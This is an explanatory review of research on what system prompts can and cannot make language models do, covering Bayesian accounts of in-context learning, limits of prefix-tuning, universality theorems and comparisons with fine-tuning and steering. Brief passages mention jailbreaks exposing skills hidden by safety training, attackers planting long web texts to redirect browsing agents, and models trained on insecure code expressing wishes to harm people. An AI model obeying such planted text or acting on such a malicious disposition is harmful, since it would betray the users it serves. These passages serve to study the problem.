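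Under Laplace's rule, a short run of flips may not give a stable prediction of 0.2. Six flips with one head give 2/8 = 0.25, and six tails give 1/8 ≈ 0.13. Eight flips with one head give 2/10 = 0.2, but if the next five flips are heads, the prediction rises to 7/15 ≈ 0.47, although the coin hasn't changed. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also starts at 20/100 = 0.2, and five more heads raise it only to 25/105 ≈ 0.24. A coin with a 20% chance of heads gives five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, but it gives two in a row 4% of the time, which moves the short prompt's prediction to 0.33 and the long one's to 0.22.

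The two prompts produce the same first prediction but leave different amounts of doubt about the coin. If language models work in a similar way, a system prompt can produce the right first answer and still leave enough probability on other behaviours for a few unusual messages to bring them back. A developer who tests only first answers won't notice this. Experiments are needed to find out how well models keep to instructions over long conversations. In the coin example, more evidence reduces the doubt. Genewein and colleagues show that if the target is a single behaviour that pretraining covered, some long enough prompt brings an ideal predictor arbitrarily close to it.

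The six-vector soft prompt did better than any six coin flips because it could put the network into internal states that no sequence of heads and tails produces. It acts on the network's circuitry and isn't really evidence in the Bayesian sense. A soft prompt even got fairly good predictions out of a transformer with random weights, which had no learned prior to update, although the predictions got worse quickly beyond the length used for tuning.

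### Mixed targets and new tasks

On the mixture of two coins, no kind of prompt reached the ideal. The soft prompt improved the predictions but left a gap, and lengthening it from 6 vectors to 25 didn't close it. Tuning all the weights reached the ideal, and so did LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to the weights. The researchers tried LoRA only on the transformer.

The ideal predictor for this mixture starts at 0.5, because either coin is possible. After five heads, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin, so it predicts 0.80 and stays close to that. No run of flips in the prompt makes a network trained on all coins behave like this. After a prompt of 98 flips with 49 heads, the network's prediction starts at 0.5, but the prompt is strong evidence for a fair coin, so five more heads raise the prediction only to 55/105 ≈ 0.52. With no prompt, five heads raise it to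 6/7 ≈ 0.86, above the ideal 0.80, and it keeps climbing if the heads continue.

The general reason is that evidence tends to concentrate the weight in one place. If the weight starts evenly spread over all coin biases, any sequence of flips produces a single peak, never peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8. Genewein and colleagues conclude that where the weight concentrates like this, a prompt can make the model match a single learned behaviour exactly but not a mixture of several, even when pretraining covered all of them.

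They also give exceptions. If pretraining had included only two coins, a balanced prompt would not rule out either one. An idealised predictor that covers every computable pattern could imitate any computable mixture, although the prompt might have to be extremely long. Whether a short prompt would suffice is an open problem. A large language model may be a little like this predictor, since its training data includes descriptions of mixtures as well as examples of their parts.

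A developer might want a practice interviewer that is friendly in half of all sessions and hostile in the other half, but consistent within each session. Sample transcripts of both kinds may produce an interviewer that is mildly brusque every time, much as the balanced flips suggested a fair coin. A written rule might work better if the model has learned to follow such rules. Writing two prompts and having ordinary software choose between them at random would be safer still, because the model then has only one behavior to produce in each session.

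The other limit concerns tasks that are new to the model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a behaviour with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. This limit applies only to behaviour substantially different from anything in the training mixture. A network that has learned the whole range of coin biases can handle a coin with a 0.2371 chance of heads, even if that exact bias never appeared in training. Genewein and colleagues admit it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model, whose pretraining mixture nobody can write down. The limit also doesn't determine what a prompt can make a fixed network compute, because that depends on the network's internal mechanisms as well as its prior.

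Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a way around the second limit. A long task that was absent from pretraining may still break down into familiar steps, such as extracting a field, converting a record and checking the result. The model then has to select only one familiar step at a time rather than the whole task. Errors accumulate from step to step, so a single unfamiliar or unstable step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the plan, and they don't address how a model might find one. The limit on new tasks is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, at least for work that people know how to divide up.

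### Imperfect Bayesians

Real language models depart measurably from Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which every Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, a learner's prediction doesn't change, on average, when it imagines further data instead of observing them. In the coin example, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.2 after a prompt with one head in eight flips. If it imagines one more flip, it imagines a head with probability 0.2, which makes its next prediction 3/11, and a tail with probability 0.8, which makes its next prediction 2/11. The average is still 0.2 × 3/11 + 0.8 × 2/11 = 0.2.

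Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on simple artificial data with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models generated short continuations, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and give the example of a drug company that uses a model to fill in the missing patients halfway through a trial. The forecast could depend on the order in which the model fills them in, even though the order carries no information.

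This is good evidence against the exact theory, at least for 2024 models. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that prior tendencies and evidence from the prompt combine roughly as Bigelow and colleagues describe, because their formula allows for diminishing returns and they fit it to averages. Genewein and colleagues argue that better models should come closer to the Bayesian ideal, but they also list reasons a model might not reach it, including limited data, imperfect training and prompts unlike anything in its pretraining data.

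Even a close fit doesn't prove that a model is inferring anything, since copying could also produce a curve that rises with the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar log-odds formula and also checks whether more complicated hypotheses need more evidence. A model that just repeats patterns from recent tokens would not be expected to show this.

A commenter on *the persona selection model* raised a different objection to the claim that post-training is also a kind of Bayesian updating, arguing that this theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code go on to express a wish to harm people. The theory's explanation is that the code is evidence of a malicious character. If the models had stayed friendly, the commenter wrote, the explanation could have been that most insecure code comes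 from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. Predictions made in advance would therefore be stronger evidence for the theory than explanations of known results.

One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked more malicious than careless. The author also cited models trained to use archaic bird names, which began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said the opposite result would have been hard to present as a success for the theory. The commenter agreed that this case was harder to dismiss. The objection still seems fair for much of the evidence, because nobody measured beforehand how strongly each behaviour suggests each character. Another commenter expects heavy reinforcement learning to make models less and less like text predictors, in which case a mixture of characters from pretraining would describe them less well.

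### Instructions are not examples

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues uses the number of examples, but most system prompts consist mainly of instructions. In Tong and colleagues' model, which includes both, the evidence for a task is a product with one factor for the instruction and one for each example. Adding examples adds factors but leaves the instruction's contribution unchanged.

A single factor can still be large. To bring a behaviour with a prior of 1% to even odds, an instruction has to be 99 times as likely under that behaviour as under its alternative. In the earlier illustration, such an instruction has the same effect as 21 examples. Post-training on instructions is meant to produce large factors, which helps explain why one plain sentence often works as well as a page of examples.

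Tong and colleagues treat ten copies of the same instruction in a prompt as a single piece of evidence, because someone chose the wording once and pasted it. Independently chosen paraphrases, each attached to its own example, can add evidence. These conclusions follow from their assumptions about where the text comes from, and a real model may respond to repetition differently.

They also consider instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task. A speaker of Indian English may write "please revert with the numbers" to mean "reply", while a model trained on a lot of code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. If the user keeps this wording and adds examples of what they want, the instruction's misleading effect stays fixed, and the growing evidence from the examples can outweigh it. If every example carries a different unfamiliar label, as may happen when software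 collects them from several companies' records, the misleading effect can grow with the evidence, and adding examples may not help.

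## What prompts can make a fixed network compute

Bayes' rule describes which learned behaviour a model is likely to show after reading a prompt. What a model with fixed weights can compute at all depends on how the prompt's tokens affect the processing of later tokens. In a transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only in a step called attention.

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, attention uses the model's weights to compute a score for that token and every earlier one. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. The token's new vector is an average of vectors computed from all those tokens, weighted by their shares. In "the broom filled the cauldron until it overflowed", for example, a layer might give "cauldron" a large share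 when processing "it". After attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. Most layers run several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel.

### Attention that a prefix can dilute but not redirect

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how putting something before the content changes what a model computes. They studied prefix-tuning, which places tuned vectors at the start of every layer. A soft prompt places them only at the start of the first layer. A tuned prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, and a soft prompt can reproduce any prompt made of words, so limits on prefix-tuning apply to ordinary prompts too.

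Suppose the exponentials for three content tokens are 6, 3 and 1, so their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A prefix token with an exponential of 10 raises the total from 10 to 20. It takes half the attention, and the content tokens now get 30%, 15% and 5%. Their ratio is still 6 : 3 : 1, and no other prefix would change it. In general, if token i gave content token j the share Aᵢⱼ before, and now gives the prefix the share aᵢ, then

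new share of j = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ.

The output of attention for token i changes from tᵢ to

aᵢv + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ,

where v is a vector computed from the prefix alone. The content affects how far the output moves towards v, but not where v is. A longer prefix supplies several such vectors, which could in principle combine differently for different content, but Petrov and colleagues found that the combination barely varied in practice. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the scores themselves and can turn 6 : 3 : 1 into 1 : 3 : 6.

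The result is exact only where a layer receives the same content vectors with and without the prefix, as the first layer does. The second layer receives vectors that the prefix has shifted, so its attention to the content can change. In a simplified two-layer case, the prefix adds terms that each depend on one content token, and it rescales the term that compares two tokens. Only fine-tuning can change the comparison itself. The theorem also covers only prompts that come before the content, as a system prompt does. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether a prompt written in words and placed after the content could do more.

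### Old skills and new ones

To test how much this limit matters, they trained very small transformers on toy tasks. One learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences completely right. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the largest.

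Another network learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the network was right about a quarter of the time on each task. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the network computed all four answers in parallel and that the shift towards v selected one of them.

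A deeper network trained on the same four tasks could also combine them. With a tuned prefix, it sorted the digits and then added one with 93% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on that combination. But it reached only 1% on a task that replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. Two transformer layers with two heads are enough to solve this task exactly. In a four-layer network, the weight-tuning method LoRA reached 92% accuracy on it, while a prefix with the same number of tuned values scored 0%.

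The LoRA result doesn't fit the attention explanation perfectly. In this experiment, LoRA changed only the small networks that process each token separately, not the attention weights. It could therefore affect attention only indirectly, by changing the vectors that later layers received, and a prefix can have indirect effects too. The comparison is good evidence that a prefix is less effective than LoRA for learning a new skill, but it doesn't establish that fixed attention is the whole reason.

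### Three rules out of 27

Petrov and colleagues also give a limit that can be understood without knowing how attention works. Suppose a network has a vocabulary of three tokens, reads one token from the user and answers with one token. A rule for this network assigns an answer to each of the three inputs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. A one-token system prompt has only three possible values. If the network has no randomness, each value produces one rule, so the prompt can select at most 3 of the 27, whatever the weights are. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it can select at most V of the V^V rules.

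Longer prompts relax this limit. The example has 27 three-token prompts, enough in principle for one per rule. More generally, a prompt that can specify any table of answers has to be about as long as the table. But few instructions are arbitrary tables, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token prompts. The number of possible prompts therefore does little to limit what a real system prompt can specify.

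The counting limit does not apply to a soft prompt, because a single vector can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues designed a network in which one vector can select any of the 27 rules. To map token 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the vector is (2/3, 3/3, 1/3), and the network looks up the entry for the user's token. Trained models also have some of this extra capacity. LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, gave 24,426 different completions when the researchers prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. When they varied one vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

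### Networks that a prompt can program

Four months later, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision, given the right prefix. This seems to contradict the same researchers' earlier result. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov recalls that he had been looking for functions that no prompt could produce, and turned to proving the reverse after several dead ends.

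The construction works on inputs that lie on a sphere, usually one with many dimensions. It resembles estimating the temperature at a point on the globe from a list of weather stations. Each vector in the prefix holds a location and the function's value there. The network attends most to the locations nearest the input, so the output is an average of mostly nearby values. Adding more vectors to the prefix improves the estimate. The network never has to redistribute attention among the input's own tokens, because all the new information is in the prefix. For sequences of T tokens, the construction uses a network with T + 2 attention layers.

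The prefix may have to be extremely long. On the eight-dimensional sphere, the smallest that the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the prefix's length by about 2³⁷⁸. When people train a network's weights instead, halving the error typically multiplies the number of weights by about 2⁸. Petrov notes that a better proof might lower the figure for prefixes.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single fixed transformer can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given a suitable prompt. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The program's instructions include moving along a tape, writing a digit, and jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 0. The transformer writes down each step as it goes and uses this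 record to work out the machine's current state. A program that runs for t steps needs at most on the order of t log t written steps. Without writing steps down, a transformer of this kind can't even tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of ones. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a version of attention that considers only the highest-scoring tokens.

These results are consistent with the earlier theorem. A prefix can't change the ratios in first-layer attention in any transformer, which is a serious limitation if the network has learned only to sort in ascending order. The 2024 proofs avoid this limitation by choosing the weights first. One network is built to interpolate between values in its prompt and the other to run programs in its prompt, so neither needs new attention patterns to perform a new task. The weights in the 2024 paper were constructed by hand,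 despite the word "pretrained" in its title. Petrov considers such weights unlikely to emerge from ordinary training and suspects that there are functions no prompt can produce, even in the best pretrained models.

The network doesn't always have to be specially built. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that, with probability 1, a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth ones, given a suitable soft prompt. Genewein and colleagues had seen a modest version of this when a soft prompt got fairly good coin predictions out of an untrained transformer. But the network contributes very little, because Hsu and Lai calculate each vector in the prompt from the network's exact weights and a sample of the function's value at one point. The prompt again works like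 the list of weather stations. For a typical smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about four times as many vectors. The theorem doesn't cover prompts made of words.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn only a limited amount of new information from a tuned prompt, however long the prompt is, and that the number of separate items it can memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This result and the universality theorems can both hold only if their assumptions differ. The difference may be that Petrov's construction needs exact arithmetic and places no limit on the size of the numbers in the prefix, whereas real models compute with limited precision and a limited range of numbers.

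### Whether the limit matters in large models

The 2023 experiments used tiny networks, and Petrov and colleagues left it to later work to test how far the results apply to large ones. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) agree that prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern language models, but doubt that fixed attention is the reason. In one test, they trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to answer questions about dates, using one example of each answer category. The model scored 21.3% with prefix-tuning and 67.4% with LoRA.

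Wang and colleagues found that the prefix significantly changed the pattern of the model's attention to the content, which is evidence against fixed attention being to blame. They plotted attention in the final layer, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the remaining shares. They also compared the internal vectors of a tuned Qwen model with those of the original, on a scale where 1 means no difference. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. LoRA usually worked better but changed these vectors much less, with a similarity of 0.998.

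The attention maps come from only one example per dataset, and the similarity scores measure attention indirectly. The findings are compatible with the theorem, which already allows attention to change after the first layer, but they weaken the argument that a limit on one layer explains poor results in a model with dozens of layers.

Wang and colleagues blame competition for attention instead. Attention shares add up to 1, so a longer prefix leaves less for the input, and vice versa. If every token had the same score, a 32-vector prefix would get half the attention with a 32-token input, but only 1% with an input of 3,168 tokens. Real scores aren't equal, and training can raise the prefix's share, but the prefix and input still compete. Their method adds the learned contribution outside the attention average, and it scored 71.2% on the date questions. This gives their explanation some support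 but doesn't settle it, because the method also replaces the prefix with a more flexible set of tuned numbers.

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that a model would fail to translate into a language it had not been trained on, even with many translated examples in the prompt. Petrov's thesis describes a later test on Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book. Large commercial models came close to human performance when the prompt included parts of the book. Further research found that the models learned mainly from the book's translated sentences and little from its grammatical explanations. A large model evidently has enough general translation skill to do more with examples than we would expect from the toy networks.

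### An ordinary system prompt

Most system prompts require only kinds of computation that the model can already do. If a model can write a short answer, decline a request or adopt a formal tone in some conversations, it has the skills to follow a prompt about length, refusals or tone. In the closest toy experiment, the network with four tasks, a single learned shift selected the right task at least 90% of the time. The attention theorem gives no reason to expect these system prompts to fail. When one does fail, as with the rhyming quatrains, a strong prior is the more likely cause.

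The universality theorems prove only that a suitable prompt exists for certain networks. That prompt may be a huge list of numbers that nobody could write as an English sentence, so the theorems don't guarantee that a prompt written in English will work. These limits matter more to a developer who wants a prompt to teach the model an unfamiliar notation or a new kind of calculation. Even then, a large model may succeed by combining skills it already has, as the digit-sorting network did.

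Petrov and colleagues point out that prompting has the advantage of leaving a model's existing skills intact, while fine-tuning sometimes erases them. The same reasoning is less comforting about safety, because if prompts can't teach a model new harmful skills, then a successful jailbreak means that the model already had the skill and safety training had only hidden it. The 2023 paper states firmly that prompts can't teach such skills, but in his thesis Petrov softened this to say that they "might be unable" to create such behaviour. The change makes sense, because in a universal network the prompt could supply the skill itself.

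Petrov doesn't find that possibility very threatening in itself, since anyone who can write out a full specification of a harmful computation could run it without the model. He worries more about agents that read web pages while they work, because an attacker could plant a long text that changes how an agent behaves in general, rather than just giving it a different instruction.

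## How far prompts move behaviour compared with other methods

Prompting has often matched or beaten methods that change the model's weights or internal state when a developer wants something the model can already do. It has done worse when a developer wants to change one quality of the output without changing the others, or wants the model to behave unlike a helpful assistant.

### Prompting against fine-tuning and steering

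*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The tests used sets of 500 concepts and two post-trained Gemma 2 models from Google, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which went before the user's request. The fine-tuning methods trained the model on 72 example answers that contained the concept. The remaining methods were forms of activation steering.

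A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the request and for being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question gets 0.

| Method | 2-billion-weight model | 9-billion-weight model |
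|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the internal state) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (steering vector learned from labelled examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The last two rows are also steering methods. Difference in means takes the model's average internal state on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled data, to break the internal state into thousands of features. The researchers steered with the feature labelled as the concept.

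Prompting tied with the best fine-tuning method on the smaller model and did much better on the larger one, though it still scored only 1.07 out of 2. The test suits prompting, because nothing in the models' training discouraged them from mentioning a bridge. It is also weak evidence about large-scale training, since it used only 72 examples, compared with about two million prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning.

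Steering has since improved. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features of sparse autoencoders. This brought them close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, although LoRA had scored well below prompting. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) steered only briefly at the start of each answer, sometimes for a single token. This often kept much of the control and did less damage to the models' general abilities. Across four models and five tasks, the method was competitive with prompting and in some settings better, so prompting's lead over steering now looks smaller than AxBench suggested.

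### A base model with three examples

A more ambitious claim is that prompting can replace much of post-training. It grew out of the view, which Lambert disputes, that post-training mostly picks a format for the model's answers. *LIMA* (2023) named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis". If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training, so *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with varied questions but consistently styled answers, and got good results.

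In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model write answers to 1,000 questions, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the text before it. The base model's first choice matched 77.7% of the tokens, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed most concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight.

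These percentages can mislead, because the base model predicted each token from the post-trained model's preceding text. If an answer begins "I'm sorry, but", a base model will also predict a refusal. One changed token near the start can decide the whole answer, even if both models predict the same tokens after it.

Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models act as assistants using only a prompt. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers. In one, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

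OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 also did slightly better with URIAL than after post-training (4.74 against 4.67), but the 7-billion-weight version did slightly worse (4.33 against 4.47). The prompted Mistral model correctly stated that Facebook had changed its name, while the fine-tuned one said it had not. Lin and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had caused the model to lose knowledge. They thought that coding, mathematics and agents might still need training.

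In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and scores each answer out of 10. Llama 2 70B with URIAL again nearly matched its post-trained version, scoring 7.11 against 7.20. The gap was much larger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after post-training, and for GPT-4, which scored 6.50 and 8.99.

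Most of GPT-4's gap came from the follow-up questions, where the base model with URIAL scored 5.04 and the post-trained model scored 9.03. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so the gap is partly due to the design of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn examples, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for its post-trained version.

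They also found that some of URIAL's success came from Lin and colleagues' software settings rather than its text. The software took the most probable token every time and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Base models do much worse when random sampling lets in unlikely tokens, but the post-trained version scored well at every setting the researchers tried.

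Adding good examples to the prompt helped until there were somewhere between 10 and 30. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on examples from the same collection, which is a fairer comparison than official post-training. On first questions, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on Mistral with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30. But fine-tuning was better on follow-up questions, even though its examples were also single exchanges. A developer with thirty good examples and no need for long conversations could reasonably have chosen prompting over fine-tuning.

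Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that LIMA and URIAL show that superficial methods work to a degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites evidence that the gains from post-training keep growing with the amount of data, which is odd if a model only has to pick up a style. Its own results support the hypothesis for how models represent a text internally, but not for the whole model, because in some models post-training reduced the information available at the point where they answer.

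Part of the trouble is that the superficial alignment hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have cited small datasets, small changes to the weights and good prompts, which are different kinds of evidence, while critics have exploited undefined words such as "knowledge". *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) replaces the question with the clearer one of whether training makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely or adds new behaviour. Fine-tuning can do either, depending on how good the example answers are. Reinforcement learning that has to stay close to the starting model may only amplify behaviour the model could already reach.

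That question is also more useful to someone writing a prompt. Three examples can bring out polite, well-organised answers because the base model was trained on many such answers. Three examples seem unlikely to replace the reinforcement learning that doubled Olmo 3's score on written constraints.

### Asking for one change and getting two

A prompt can produce the requested change and also an unrequested one, as when Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code made the coding worse. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures this by giving every text a position on several scales from 0 to 1, such as reading difficulty and formality. The original text is at z₀, the user wants it at z\*, and the model's version ends up at ẑ. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z\*.

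Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3. A user asks for something harder to read, with a difficulty of 0.7, and wants the formality left alone. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
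- Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41. Measuring reading difficulty alone would show that the model made three-quarters of the requested change, but would not show the larger change in formality.

Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite 64 texts, each with 32 different goals. They used simple formulas to measure difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, where random guessing would give 0.770, and a median orthogonality of 0.718, which measures side effects. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but size did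 little to reduce side effects.

When users asked for text that was harder to read, the models tended to make it more formal too. The error was larger when a request went against this link, such as "harder to read and less formal" (0.535), than when it went along with it (0.404). The Bayesian account can explain this. A request for difficult text is also evidence about the kind of document wanted, and most documents with difficult text are formal.

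More careful prompts didn't solve the problem. Adding instructions about how to make each change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's miscalibration to 0.444. Combining direct instructions with a request to change nothing else reduced the side effects a little, but they remained severe.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest one worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites, but the prompt hadn't made them likely. Generating more attempts is an inefficient way to find them, since each doubling lowered the error by at most 0.031.

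Reinforcement learning made good rewrites more common. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while keeping the best of 128 attempts from the model before this training gave 0.210. It did not reduce side effects, which went from 0.147 to 0.160. However, the 0.147 is misleadingly low because the model had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

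Chang and colleagues also say the training separated difficulty from formality, because side effects became about equally large whether a request followed the usual link between the two or went against it. But the difference shrank mainly because side effects grew from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that followed the link. Training was better than prompting at making the requested change, though neither was good at avoiding side effects.

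### Turning up the system prompt

A model told to play a six-year-old may still answer "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, attribute this to post-training, which makes a knowledgeable assistant's answer so likely that a conflicting system prompt often can't outweigh it. They used a method called contrastive decoding to strengthen the prompt's effect without rewriting it.

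A model first gives every token a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Dong and colleagues compute the scores twice for each new token, once with the developer's system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def). They then draw the token from

softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)).

The difference in brackets is what the developer's prompt contributed, and α sets how much of it to add again. With α = 0, the model runs as usual.

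For example, a medical assistant's system prompt might tell it to refuse nonmedical questions, and a user might ask about quantum mechanics. This simplified example uses invented numbers and allows only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. Under the default prompt, the log odds of refusing are −4, or a 2% chance. The developer's prompt adds 3, raising them to −1, or 27%. With α = 1, the software adds another 3, raising them to 2, or 88%.

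Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and their largest gain was on this kind of restriction. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.9% of off-topic questions with the plain system prompt and 62.8% with α = 3. It still accepted 96% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 99%. For this result, they replaced the default prompt with one describing the behaviour they wanted to avoid, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything.

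The other models gained 4 to 17 points from the same treatment, except Qwen-2.5-7B, which refused fewer off-topic questions than before. The method was much less selective when the contrast was the default prompt. At α = 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of off-topic questions but accepted only 44% of legitimate ones. Acceptance fell for all five models with this contrast, although Dong and colleagues describe it as stable.

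Even so, the 45-point increase shows how weak the plain prompt's effect was. The prompt moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change most answers. The method changed neither the developer's request nor the weights, so better wording was not the main thing missing. The method helped little on questions designed to trick the model. Llama-3.1-8B refused 1.4% of these with the plain prompt and 4.8% with the method. It may not have recognised them as off-topic, which would have left the method little to amplify.

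The plain prompt had even less effect when the researchers asked a model to play a student who struggles with mathematics. Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right, almost the same as when it played a good student (92.5%). With amplification at α = 2, the weak student's score fell to 11%. The good student's score also fell, to 75.5%, so strong amplification does some general damage to performance.

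Setting α = 1 raised accuracy by 1 to 8.5 points on instructions about length and format, which don't conflict with being helpful. Every model did worse at α = 2 than at α = 1. When Dong and colleagues wrote the same constraints in five ways, accuracy with the plain prompts ranged from 57% to 64%. With α = 1, the lowest of the five scores was higher than the best plain one. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's logits, so a developer who uses a closed model through an ordinary interface may not be able to apply it.

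### Image features that prompts could not reach

In all these examples, the model had the information it needed to follow the prompt. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the model may have lacked that information. The researchers studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and built pictures in which different features pointed to different objects. For example, a picture might have a bicycle on the left and a teapot on the right. The model had to choose one object from a list of 16. Software then searched for the wording that best directed the model to a particular feature, and the researchers tested the best prompts on new kinds of object.

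On the four main models, prompts about the left, right, top or bottom of the picture, the pictured object, or words written over the object worked almost every time. Qwen3.5-9B based its answer on the written word in 12% of cases when the question was neutral and in 98.5% when the prompt asked for it. Prompts that asked for the foreground or background object succeeded only 54% to 76% of the time, and prompts about a colour channel made little difference.

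The preference that was hardest to change with prompts was for phase over amplitude. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The researchers combined the amplitudes of one object's picture with the phases of another's. People named the object that supplied the phases 97% of the time, and the models did so almost always. The best prompts raised the share of answers naming the object that supplied the amplitudes only from 0.3% to 2.2%. The share naming neither object rose from 4.1% to 28.6%, so most of the changed answers were still wrong.

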